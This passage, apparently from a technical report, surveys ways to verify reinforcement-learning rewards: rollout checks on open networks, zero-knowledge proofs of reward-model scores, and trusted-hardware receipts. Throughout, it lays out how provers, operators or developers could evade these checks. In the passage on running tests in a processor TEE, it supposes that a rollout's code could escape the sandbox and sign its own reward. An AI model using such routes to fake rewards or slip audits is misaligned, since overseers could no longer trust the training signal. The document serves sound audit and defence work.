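The payment rules must also discourage workers from compressing the model. The network pays only for matched tokens, but a 4-bit model generates tokens so much faster that, without a minimum match rate, a worker with an RTX 3090 card could earn 59% more per second by using one. The minimum excludes 4-bit models. Workers with 8-bit weights may take part, but they lose pay for each mismatch.

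A software fault can make such a system punish honest workers. In one early case, when a graphics card ran short of memory and paused an answer, the worker's software miscounted its position and used the wrong noise from then on. This affected 47.5% of honest rollouts on RTX 3090 cards and 21.5% on the larger A6000. After fixing the fault, Fanucci and El Hassani checked 44.9 million positions and found none wrong.

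### Results from the lab and the network

In small training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model and a large mismatch between worker and trainer, uncorrected training collapsed after 41 and 44 steps at the higher of two learning rates. Training with substitution stayed stable and did about as well as training with a correction that used the worker's true probabilities. With a realistic 8-bit worker, however, uncorrected training did not collapse within 120 steps, and its average reward was about 0.05 higher than with substitution.

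The main run trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps in October and November 2026, using rollouts from 161 accounts. Worker and trainer results matched on 97.9% of the uncertain tokens, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of the tokens it trained on. The model improved on all eight tests, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. In lab tests, the required noise slowed a worker by 0.7% at 16-bit precision and by up to 1.7% at 8-bit.

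These results show that the system works on an open network, but not that substitution is the reason, since no run was done without it for comparison. The figures also come from the network's own developers. There is some evidence that the check catches bad work in practice. Early in the run, one worker's match rates fell as low as 58%, and the network rejected eight of that worker's groups. Fanucci and El Hassani could not tell whether the worker was cheating or its software was broken.

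### When the developer is the suspect

INTELLECT-2 and Reliquary protect a trainer from its workers, and both assume that the trainer is honest. An auditor who doubts the developer would need to repeat the checks independently. The developer could commit to the rollouts and their TOPLOC proofs during the run, and the auditor could then pick some rollouts at random and run them through the policy model. The auditor would need the model's weights from every step that produced one of those rollouts. One copy of INTELLECT-2's weights was 62 gigabytes, so keeping 100 versions would take about 6 terabytes.

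Reliquary's fixed noise could also help an auditor. The coordinator publishes a hash of the secret behind the noise when it adopts a new version of the weights, and reveals the secret more than 16 versions later. Anyone who has the weights and the rollouts can then recompute the match rates. But the coordinator generates the secret, so it could try many before publishing the hash, as a developer could with a grader's seed. Making the noise also depend on public randomness released after the hash would prevent this.

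All these checks require the auditor to run the policy model. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to either give a trusted auditor access to them or prove the computation without revealing them.

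## Proving a reward model's score without revealing the model

A developer who wants to keep a reward model secret can commit to its weights, publish a score and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. A zkVM could in principle generate this proof, but it would take far too long. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 8 trillion multiplications and additions to process a 512-token answer. Proving them would take about 19 hours at 120 million cycles per second, the speed estimated earlier for four GPUs.

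Specialised provers are much faster because most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which has a short proof. They represent the network as an arithmetic circuit, a series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that many of these provers use the sumcheck method because it suits computations arranged in layers.

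### Turning decimals into whole numbers

The whole numbers belong to a finite field. They run from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and any larger result is replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. The examples below use *p* = 101, but the primes used in practice are far larger.

A reward model's weights and activations are decimals, so the developer first multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds to whole numbers. With a scale of 16, 0.37 becomes 6 and −0.25 becomes −4, which the field stores as 97. Multiplying 6 by 97 gives 582, which has a remainder of 77 when divided by 101. In this field, 77 stands for −24. Both factors were scaled by 16, so the result is divided by 256, which gives about −0.094, compared with the exact answer of −0.0925.

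Wrapping can let a prover cheat by passing off 9 as the product of 10 and 11, because 10 × 11 equals 9 in this field. The prime of about 254 bits that Liao and colleagues use is large enough that honest results don't wrap. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a 31-bit prime, which makes the arithmetic faster but requires proving limits on the size of the numbers at every step.

### Checking a matrix product at random points

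Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C for these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

> A = [1, 2; 3, 4]  B = [5, 6; 7, 8]  C = [19, 22; 43, 50]

The verifier could multiply A by B and compare, but it can also test a random blend of the entries:

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say *u* = 3 for rows and *v* = 5 for columns.
2. Blending the rows of A with weights 1 − *u* = −2 and *u* = 3 gives −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8).
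3. Blending the columns of B with weights 1 − *v* = −4 and *v* = 5 gives −4 × (5, 7) + 5 × (6, 8) = (10, 12).
4. Multiplying these two results term by term and adding gives 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166.
5. Blending both the rows and the columns of C gives 8 × 19 − 10 × 22 − 12 × 43 + 15 × 50, which is also 166.

In the field, both results are 65. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, step 5 would give 181, or 80 in the field. The error adds *u* × *v* to the result, so it goes undetected only if *u* or *v* is 0. The chance of that is 2% when *p* is 101 and negligible when *p* is a 254-bit prime.

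Steps 2 and 3 still require someone to read all of A and B, and B may hold the secret weights. Sumcheck avoids this. The sum in step 4 has two terms, 7 × 10 and 8 × 12. The prover writes both as values of one polynomial:

> g(k) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k²

At *k* = 0 this gives 70, and at *k* = 1 it gives 96. The verifier receives the polynomial, checks that these two values add up to 166, and picks a random *k*, say 4, where the polynomial gives 198. The verifier needs only one number from each matrix to check this value. A blended at (3, 4) is 11, and B blended at (4, 5) is 18. Since 11 × 18 = 198, the claim passes. A prover who lied about C would have to send a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most two values of *k*.

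Each round halves the number of terms, so larger matrices need more rounds. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the verifier handles only 12 short polynomials and one number from each of the three matrices.

The prover must commit to the matrices before it learns the random numbers. If it knew that *u* would be 3 and *v* would be 5, it could change 19 to 4 and 50 to 58 in C, and the blend would still be 166. In practice, both sides derive the random numbers by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, so they don't need to be online together.

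### Lookup tables for everything else

Neural networks also use functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication, such as the exponential in the attention layers. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of allowed input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Suppose the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network looked up 1, 3 and 3. The prover commits to these values and to how often it used each entry, which is 0, 1, 0 and 2 times. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and checks that two sums of fractions match:

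> 1/(5+1) + 1/(5+3) + 1/(5+3) = 0/(5+0) + 1/(5+1) + 0/(5+2) + 2/(5+3)

Both sides equal 5/12. If the prover had used 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/9, and the sums would match for only a few values of the random number. A real proof does this arithmetic in the finite field and packs each input and its output into one number.

Wrapping creates a loophole here too. In a field of 101 numbers, a false value used exactly 101 times adds nothing to the sum, because 101 counts as 0. Solberg's prover makes 108 billion lookups for a 4,096-token text, but its prime is only about 2.1 billion, so he splits the lookups into 103 batches, each with its own counts.

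Tables also check rounding. To bring a product of 42 from scale 256 back to scale 16, the prover writes 42 = 2 × 16 + 10 and continues with 2. A table of the numbers 0 to 15 shows that 10 is a valid remainder. Without this check, the prover could write 42 = 1 × 16 + 26 and continue with 1.

### Tying the proof to one set of weights

The sumcheck example ended with a claim that B, blended at (4, 5), equals 18. If the verifier accepted this without proof, the prover could use any weights it liked. A polynomial commitment, which is a short value that fixes a polynomial, prevents this. The prover can later open the commitment, which means proving the polynomial's value at any given point.

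Liao and colleagues use a scheme called KZG. Suppose the secret weights are the coefficients of f(X) = 3 + 2X + X². To show that f(4) = 27, the prover divides f(X) − 27 by X − 4 and gets exactly X + 6. If it claimed 28, the division would leave a remainder. The verifier checks the division without seeing f or the quotient, using a secret point hidden in the scheme's public parameters. Anyone who learned that point could forge proofs, so whoever creates the parameters has to destroy it. Another protocol, Gemini, converts claims about blended matrices into claims like f(4) = 27.

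Sable instead commits to the weights with a Merkle tree over an encoded copy of them. This needs no secret point, and anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute the root.

### VRMaaS: a proof for each reward

In VRMaaS, Liao and colleagues combine these parts into a proof for a single reward. The provider runs the reward model in whole numbers and records every operation in order. The last operation turns the model's final representation of the last token into the score. The proof uses sumcheck for the arithmetic and lookup tables for the other functions and the rounding. It also links each operation's output to the next one's input, because otherwise a prover could mix correct steps from different computations.

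The provider returns the reward in a package that the paper calls an artifact. The last column shows whether the generic proof in the substitution experiment described earlier detected a change to each item.

| Item in the artifact | What it fixes | Generic proof noticed a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | The service, requester, prompt, response, nonce and policy identifier | No |
| Reward | The published score | Yes |
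| Proof of the computation | The steps from the first layer's input to the score | Yes |
| Order of proof steps | Which step each part of the proof covers | No |
| Commitment to the weights | The registered reward model | No |
| Openings of the weights | The link between the weights and the computation | Not tested |
| Verifier identifier | The program that checks the artifact | No |
| Configuration identifier | Scales, lookup tables and rounding rules | No |

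VRMaaS detects such changes by including the request, model, verifier and configuration identifiers in the input to the hash that produces the random challenges. A proof made for one request therefore has the wrong challenges for any other.

Liao and colleagues also tampered with complete artifacts from their 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter reward models. They altered each in 13 ways, including changing the reward, substituting different weights and attaching an old artifact to a new request. The verifier rejected all 39 altered artifacts and accepted the three untouched ones. The designers had anticipated these substitutions, so the result shows that the checks work as intended, but not how they would stand up to an outside attacker looking for mistakes.

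### Where the time goes

The tests ran on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and a 192-core processor. Each row gives the average time in seconds over one to five runs.

| Reward model | Tokens | Running the model | Proving the computation | Binding the weights | Total | Share spent on binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 256 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 37.9 | 49.8 | 76% |
| 1 billion | 1,024 | 6.9 | 28.2 | 55.4 | 94.3 | 59% |
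| 3 billion | 512 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 94.3 | 122.9 | 77% |
| 8 billion | 512 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 154.6 | 206.1 | 75% |

The total also includes recording the steps, a check by the provider and exporting the artifact. For the 8-billion-parameter model, binding takes three quarters of the time. This step opens the commitment to show that the computation used the registered weights. Each proof requires the weights' values at new random points, so the provider can't reuse old openings and has to process the weights again for every request.

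Binding time therefore depends more on the size of the model than on the length of the answer. When the text for the smallest model grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, proving the computation took 4.2 times as long, but binding took only 1.5 times as long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in proofs of fine-tuning, where the time to open fixed weights hardly changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens.

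Proving the scores of several answers together would spread this work across them. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove one 4,096-token text but only 253 seconds for four, partly because they share the work on the weights. The answers in a GRPO group would suit this approach, since one reward model scores them all. The VRMaaS prototype proves each request separately.

Better software has already cut the time VRMaaS takes to bind the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model for a 1,024-token text, from 3,802 seconds in an earlier version to 198 in the current one. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, and the earlier one didn't even prove the matrix products inside the attention layers.

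An auditor can check an artifact in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds without the model's weights. Rescoring the answer requires the weights but is faster, because an A100 can normally run an 8-billion-parameter model over 512 tokens in a fraction of a second. Rescoring is therefore the better choice for a reward model with public weights.

### How far the proved score drifts from the original

The proof covers the whole-number version of the reward model, not the original. Liao and colleagues gave both 200 pairs of answers at each length and recorded how often the two versions preferred the same answer. The average difference in score is in brackets.

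| Tokens | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98% (0.15) | 99% (0.09) | 97.5% (0.11) |
| 256 | 97.5% (0.31) | 98% (0.23) | 97.5% (0.24) |
| 512 | 96.5% (0.57) | 97.5% (0.74) | 96% (0.94) |
| 1,024 | 93.5% (0.91) | 95% (1.73) | 94% (2.33) |

With 200 pairs, these percentages are uncertain by a few points, so the differences between models mean little. But agreement falls with length for all three models, and the average difference in score grows at every step.

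Liao and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors that build up in longer texts. This could happen in attention, for example, where each token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. With 128 tokens the average weight is 1/128, and with 1,024 it is 1/1,024. If the whole-number version rounded weights to the nearest 1/4,096, the rounding error could reach 1.6% of the average weight in the shorter text and 12.5% in the longer one. Later layers would then pass on these errors and add their own.

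They did not test which step causes the drift. Solberg's results for a different whole-number format suggest that the precision of the queries and keys, the numbers from which a model calculates its attention weights, matters more than the precision of that calculation. Computing the weights precisely did not improve the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model, but giving the queries and keys more digits removed 37% of the gap to the original.

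At 1,024 tokens, the two versions of the largest model disagreed on 12 pairs, 10 of which had similar original scores. The other two involved large errors. In one, the original scores were 29.0 and 30.5, and the proved scores were 37.8 and 35.6.

Liao and colleagues suggest that a service accept a configuration without a warning only if agreement is at least 97% and the average error is at most 0.5, among other conditions. None of the configurations with 512 or 1,024 tokens meets both thresholds, although in their summary they list the smallest model at 512 tokens as accepted without a warning. Reasoning models often write answers of several thousand tokens, much longer than any in these tests.

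### Which score should training use?

A developer could train on the original score and prove the whole-number score as a check. The auditor would then need to allow a tolerance between the two, which brings the risk of manipulation described earlier. The tolerance would have to be wide because, for the largest model at 1,024 tokens, 5% of proved scores differed from the original by more than 7.3 points, enough to reverse the order of two similar answers.

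Differences between the original and proved scores can reverse what the model learns even when no one cheats. In the second of the two large errors, the two answers had original scores of 25.8 and 24.1 but proved scores of 27.0 and 28.2. If these two answers formed a GRPO group, the original scores would give them advantages of +1 and −1, while the proved scores would give them −1 and +1.

It's therefore safer to train on the proved score and declare the whole-number model as the grader. The proof then covers the exact score used in training, so no tolerance is needed. The provider can return the score immediately and the proof later, as Liao and colleagues propose for cases where nothing important depends on the score yet.

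The developer then has to decide whether the whole-number model grades well enough. Across the 12 settings, its accuracy on the benchmark's own labels ranged from 4 points below the original's to 2 points above. The largest drop, from 87% to 83%, was for the largest model at 1,024 tokens. That is only eight pairs out of 200, but together with the large scoring errors, it is a reason to use finer rounding before training on long answers.

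Proving the original floating-point computation would avoid this choice. Song (2026, *FlashProve-Next*) claims to do this for language-model services without changing how they run the model, and reports no false rejections in several million checks. But one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and part of the argument that the proof hides its inputs is still unproven. Song is an independent researcher working alone, so others need to confirm the claim.

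### What the proof leaves out

The VRMaaS proof does not cover the conversion of text into numbers. The request identifier contains a hash of the response, but the proof does not connect that hash to the numbers the model received. A dishonest provider could therefore attach the hash of a bad answer to a valid proof about a good one. The requester can prevent this by preparing the numbers itself. Solberg's proof starts from the tokens, so the gap is a limit of the VRMaaS prototype rather than of the method.

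Liao and colleagues also provide a 164-byte proof for a smart contract, a blockchain program that could release a worker's payment. The contract checks some intermediate values and confirms that the proof matches the supplied reward and identifiers. It does not check the full computation, so it should release the payment only after an auditor has accepted the complete artifact.

Finally, the artifact does not fully hide the weights from the auditor. In the matrix example, the verifier learned that B blended at (4, 5) equals 18. Written out, this is an equation with the four secret weights as unknowns:

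> 12 × (top left) − 15 × (top right) − 16 × (bottom left) + 20 × (bottom right) = 18

With four such equations from different random points, the verifier could solve for all four weights. A real model has billions of unknowns, but every proof reveals more equations. Sable has the same weakness, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. If a reward model leaked at that rate, a run with 512 rewards per step, like DeepSeek's, would reveal it in under 40 steps. Some commitments hide the opened values, but the VRMaaS prototype doesn't use them.

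### Faster provers for language models

Other researchers have built provers for ordinary language models, which do nearly the same computation as reward models. zkLLM (2024) proved the computations of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and zkGPT (2025) proved those of GPT-2, a small model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) then proved the generation of whole texts by checking the finished text instead of repeating the computation for each new token. FlashProve (Anthropic, 2026) proves the computations of a Llama 4 model, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

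| System | Model | Hardware | Reported time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | 21.8 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3, 270 million | Ordinary servers | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| VRMaaS | 8 billion | A100 GPU | 206 seconds for 512 tokens | Not fully from auditors |
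| Sable | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (16 billion per token) | H100 GPU | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, rounding and input length. The differences are still large. The time per parameter per token is about 50 trillionths of a second for VRMaaS, 30 for zkLLM and 0.7 for Sable. Newer hardware explains part of this. VRMaaS also spends most of its time on the weights, and a longer text would spread that work over more tokens. Each multiplication in its 254-bit field takes several ordinary GPU operations, most of which Sable avoids by using a small field.

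FlashProve is about as fast as Sable per active parameter and token, and it hides the weights. Its speed depends on batching. The 24 texts took about 9 seconds each, whereas *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, cites a FlashProve time of 58.8 seconds for a single text and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. By default, FlashProve processes a text and proves the most likely next token. A reward model also processes a text once and produces its result at the last position, so replacing the choice of token with a score looks like a modest change. According to Solberg, each commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches, which would matter in a long training run.

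In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) aim for flexibility by building separate proofs for common operations and combining them into a proof of the whole model. A developer could therefore add a reward head without designing a new proof system. They also report smaller proofs and less work for the verifier than earlier systems.

### Graders that write a judgement

Some graders are language models that write out an assessment before giving a score. Liao and colleagues think their artifact could carry such a score, but the proof would have to change to cover every token of the assessment, the random choices used to sample those tokens, the stopping rule and the step that extracts the score from the text.

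These additions need not slow the prover much. Sable already covers token choice and stopping, and its proving time depends on the total length of the text and barely on who wrote which part. Proving random choices added 304 to the 108 billion lookups, with no measurable delay. Sable's random seed depends on a value from the client, but a developer proving its own grader's judgements has no separate client, so the seed would have to come from a source the developer can't influence.

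FlashProve does not check the stopping rule, so a reply that has been cut short passes as a complete one. If a grader wrote "Score: 10" and produced each digit separately, the developer could drop the last digit and prove a score of 1.

Rounding has a larger effect on a written judgement than on a single score. Solberg gave the original and whole-number versions of a 32-billion-parameter model the same Wikipedia text, and their most likely next tokens differed at 13.7% of positions. A model's own writing is more predictable than Wikipedia text, so fewer tokens should differ, but after the first difference the two judgements can diverge. On a set of school mathematics problems, the whole-number version of another model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. It still got 92.2% of the problems right, compared with 93.9% for the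 original. Two versions of a grader could also reach the same verdict in most cases but give different reasons, so an auditor couldn't check the proved judgement by comparing it word for word with the original model's.

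## Computing rewards inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even someone who controls the operating system can't read or change what runs inside it. If the grader runs there, the hardware can sign a statement identifying the grader program, and computing the reward takes little longer than usual. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that needs minutes for a zero-knowledge proof could return a signed score in well under a second. But anyone who relies on the score must trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the chip.

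Early TEEs protected a single, specially written program. Newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, protect a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, so a developer can move an existing grader into one without rewriting it.

### From the chip's key to a signed reward

The evidence starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how this key certifies further keys, which the chip uses to sign reports about its own state. A reward could pass through the following steps:

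1. Before training, the developer publishes the grader's software image and the measurement it should produce. A measurement is a hash of the software that the chip has loaded.
2. When the TEE starts, the hardware measures each component before running it.
3. The grader creates a new pair of signing keys inside the TEE. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the grader's public key.
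4. An auditor checks that the manufacturer certified the chip's key and that the measurement matches the published one. The auditor now knows which public key belongs to the declared grader.
5. For each rollout, the grader computes the reward and signs a record of the prompt, the rollout, the grader version and the reward.

The chip combines the measurements in a register that software can add to but cannot reset while the machine runs:

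> new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next component)

Changing, omitting or reordering any component changes the final measurement, so an engineer who made the grader more lenient would produce a different one. An operator who typed in a reward of 1 by hand would not have the key to sign it.

A matching measurement identifies the code, but according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), it indicates trustworthy code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild exactly the same image from it. If the grader is secret, an auditor can inspect the source privately, build the image and publish only the measurement. Outsiders can then check that the measurement in each reward's attestation matches the published one.

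The startup measurement may also miss files that the grader loads later, such as a reward model's weights. The measured program should hash those files itself and stop if their hashes don't match the declared ones.

### Evidence about a machine and evidence about a result

Steps 1 to 4, called remote attestation, establish only what software is on the machine. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes this from proof of execution, which is evidence that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. A developer could truthfully attest that one machine runs the declared grader and then train on rewards from another machine. Only step 5 connects the attestation to a particular reward.

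One way to make this connection is to request a new report from the chip for each reward. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a program inside the TEE requests a report that includes a hash of its input and output. But each report requires a call to the hardware, and the time for these calls would add up over millions of rewards. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a faster method that attests to a signing key once and then signs all later results with it. It also covers a whole batch with a single signature over a Merkle root. With DeepSeek's settings, one signature could cover all 8,192 rewards from a round of rollouts.

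This makes the chip's report older than most of the rewards that depend on it. An intruder who took over the grader through a software bug an hour after it started could sign false rewards that would still pass the auditor's checks.

### What a receipt contains

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for signed records of single results. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The July 2026 version has a single author, at the company Cyntrisec. It is not a standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

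A receipt has 16 required fields and up to two optional ones, and is usually smaller than a kilobyte. The format is meant for any single run of an AI model, so the second column below shows how its main fields could apply to rewards.

| Field | Content for a reward | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the reward model's files | Yes, against a published hash |
| Request hash | Hash of the prompt and rollout | Yes, with the original text |
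| Response hash | Hash of the reward | Yes, with the reward |
| Nonce (optional) | A random value that the auditor supplied | Only the auditor who supplied it |
| Attestation hash | Hash of the chip's signed report | Yes, with a copy of the report |
| Measurements | Hashes of the loaded software | Yes, by comparing them with the chip's report |
| Time and sequence number | When and in what order the grader signed | No |
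| Security mode | "Production" or "evaluation" | No |

The hashes let an auditor check which request and response a receipt covers, but not whether the reward is right for that rollout. For that, the auditor relies on the measured program having computed the response from the request. The link in step 3 between the signing key and the chip's report is therefore essential. Without it, anyone could sign a receipt with their own key and attach a genuine report from another machine.

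The auditor also has to require the measurements that identify the application. On TDX, Intel's version of the technology, these are optional, and the format requires only the measurements that identify the underlying platform. A receipt could therefore have a valid format but omit the evidence that the declared grader was running.

The receipt format has no field for the training step, the policy version or the rollout's position in its group, and verifiers must reject receipts with extra fields. A developer could instead put these items in the request, where the request hash would cover them.

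Receipts don't show that a set of results is complete. If the grader is a language model that samples its judgements at random, the developer could submit the same rollout ten times, obtain ten valid receipts and train on the highest score. The sequence number does little to prevent this because it restarts whenever the program does. Tsyrulnikov leaves completeness to an outside system such as a public log. Deriving the grader's random seed from the request would remove most of the benefit of resubmitting.

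Cyntrisec has tested the format on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but only the receipts its software produces on Amazon's are linked to the chip's report in the way the draft requires. One of the Google machines had a GPU with confidential computing, but the receipt covered only the processor. The draft forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence that the GPU was protected.

### Running tests in a processor TEE

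One advantage of a TEE over a zkVM for graders that run code is that a confidential virtual machine has an operating system, which can keep a program under test from accessing the grader's memory. But the hardware protects the grader only from threats outside the virtual machine. If a rollout's code escaped the operating system's restrictions, it could read the signing key and sign its own reward. Running the tests in one virtual machine and keeping the key in another would be safer.

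Trusted hardware also makes private tests easier to handle, because the developer can encrypt them and release the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same procedure for secret model weights. The grader must block network access, because a rollout could otherwise send the tests to someone else without breaking any encryption.

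The operator can exploit time limits because it decides how much processor time the TEE gets, even though it can't see inside. By slowing the machine at the right moment, the operator could make a correct program exceed its two-second limit and obtain a valid receipt for a reward of 0. On Amazon's TEE, the operator's system also supplies the clock. The limit on instructions suggested earlier would prevent this attack.

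*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much a processor TEE slows demanding work by running Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters entirely on Intel processors. The TEE reduced throughput, the text processed per second, by less than 10% and increased delays by less than 20%. Test suites start many short programs and read many files, so their slowdown could differ. With a 20% slowdown, a two-second test suite would take 2.4 seconds, compared with the earlier estimate of 50 seconds for a zkVM on four GPUs. Such a slowdown can push a program past its time limit and change its reward, so the developer should train on the reward that the TEE returns, as with proved scores.

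### Running a reward model on a protected GPU

Large reward models need a GPU, whose memory is outside the processor's TEE. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore offer a confidential computing mode. Each GPU has a built-in signing key and produces its own report, which the auditor checks together with the processor's. The hardware encrypts data between the processor and the GPU, and newer systems also encrypt traffic between GPUs.

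The reward model runs in its original form, which avoids the rounding errors of proofs that use whole numbers. The measured program can also convert text into tokens, a step the VRMaaS proof leaves out. It could also remove the chain of thought before grading, and its receipts would then help an auditor establish what the grader received.

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. In the table below, the H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), the B200 figures from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), and the B300 figures from NVIDIA. The H100 study reports slowdowns of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated by dividing the lost throughput by the protected speed. The table divides by the normal speed instead, as the B200 study does.

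| GPUs | Model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Patched, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
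| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same as above | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched, 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| B300 system | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Model size alone explains little of the slowdown. On a single B200, the 8-billion-parameter model lost over a third of its speed with standard software, while the 72-billion-parameter model lost almost none with patched software. Asad and Grunseid trace most of the single-GPU loss to commands and small data transfers between the processor and GPU. Sending a command takes about 16 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 normally. In a simulated model that sent 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long, or 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the commands into one.

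A larger batch can raise or lower the loss. It spreads the delay for each command over more requests, but with several GPUs it also increases the encrypted traffic between them. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, the loss was negligible for up to 8 requests at once and about 5% for 64 or more. In NVIDIA's tests with 1,024-token inputs and outputs, the loss rose from 2.0% with 4 requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256.

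Vendors produced some of the most favourable figures. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the table in its article includes losses of several percent. Asad and Grunseid work at the vendor Confidential.ai, and their headline loss of 1% to 3% requires patches that were not yet standard. *Confidential LLM Inference* found losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, about half of what Wang and colleagues measured on the same type of GPU. Given these differences, a buyer would have to test the software they plan to run.

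None of these tests used a reward model, which reads a finished answer in one pass and generates no text. On one GPU, this should reduce the overhead of confidential mode. Scoring sixteen 512-token answers together with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 130 trillion operations, or 130 milliseconds at a quadrillion operations a second. If the pass needs 185 commands, as one of the B200 tests did for each token, confidential mode adds about 2 milliseconds, or less than 2%. However, on the H100 the time before a model's first token, which includes reading the prompt and waiting for other requests, rose by 22% and 28%. The study didn't investigate the cause.

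A reward model that needs several GPUs would probably slow down more. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading text, and encryption slows this exchange. Grading is mostly reading, so the 14.4% slowdown with short answers is a better guide to it than the 3% slowdown with long ones.

Switching between reward models is also slow. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second for copying data to a protected GPU, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, a 16-gigabyte reward model takes 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models on one H100 and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection. A run with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety should therefore keep both in GPU memory.

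Attestation itself adds very little overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) added an attestation layer to a confidential virtual machine running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 and measured no further slowdown.

Even so, no published reinforcement-learning run seems to have used graders attested in this way. The closest example is an illustration on a product page, *Private Training*, from the cloud company Phala. It lists a job that trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a safety reward model on two protected H200s, but gives no results. Designs exist for similar tasks. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses a TEE to let outsiders audit the assessment of grant applications while keeping the model secret.

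### What the auditor has to trust

A valid receipt is good evidence only if several other things hold. Tsyrulnikov lists most of them as explicit assumptions.

| What the auditor relies on | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The chip's design and firmware | Other software on the machine reads or changes the grader |
| The manufacturer's signing keys | Whoever has them certifies a chip that doesn't exist |
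| The chip's own signing key | Whoever extracts it signs false reports |
| Physical custody of the machine | Someone tampers with the memory or extracts keys |
| The grader's code | A bug lets a rollout or an intruder sign false rewards |
| The auditor's own checks | The auditor accepts a chip in debug mode or with outdated firmware |

The manufacturer can repair faulty firmware and tell auditors to reject the old version, but auditors still have to decide what to do about receipts that the old version signed. If researchers find a flaw in June, an auditor can't be sure that nobody exploited it in March. Recomputing a sample of the affected rewards would provide some reassurance.

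Attacks that require physical access are harder to repair. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used inexpensive equipment connected between a processor and its memory. The attacks broke the guarantee that nobody outside the TEE can read its data and, in some cases, the guarantee that nobody outside can alter it. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered signing keys from Intel processors, which let the researchers forge attestation reports. This also affects protected GPUs, because an auditor relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU is attached to a genuine TEE. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

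### When the suspect owns the machine

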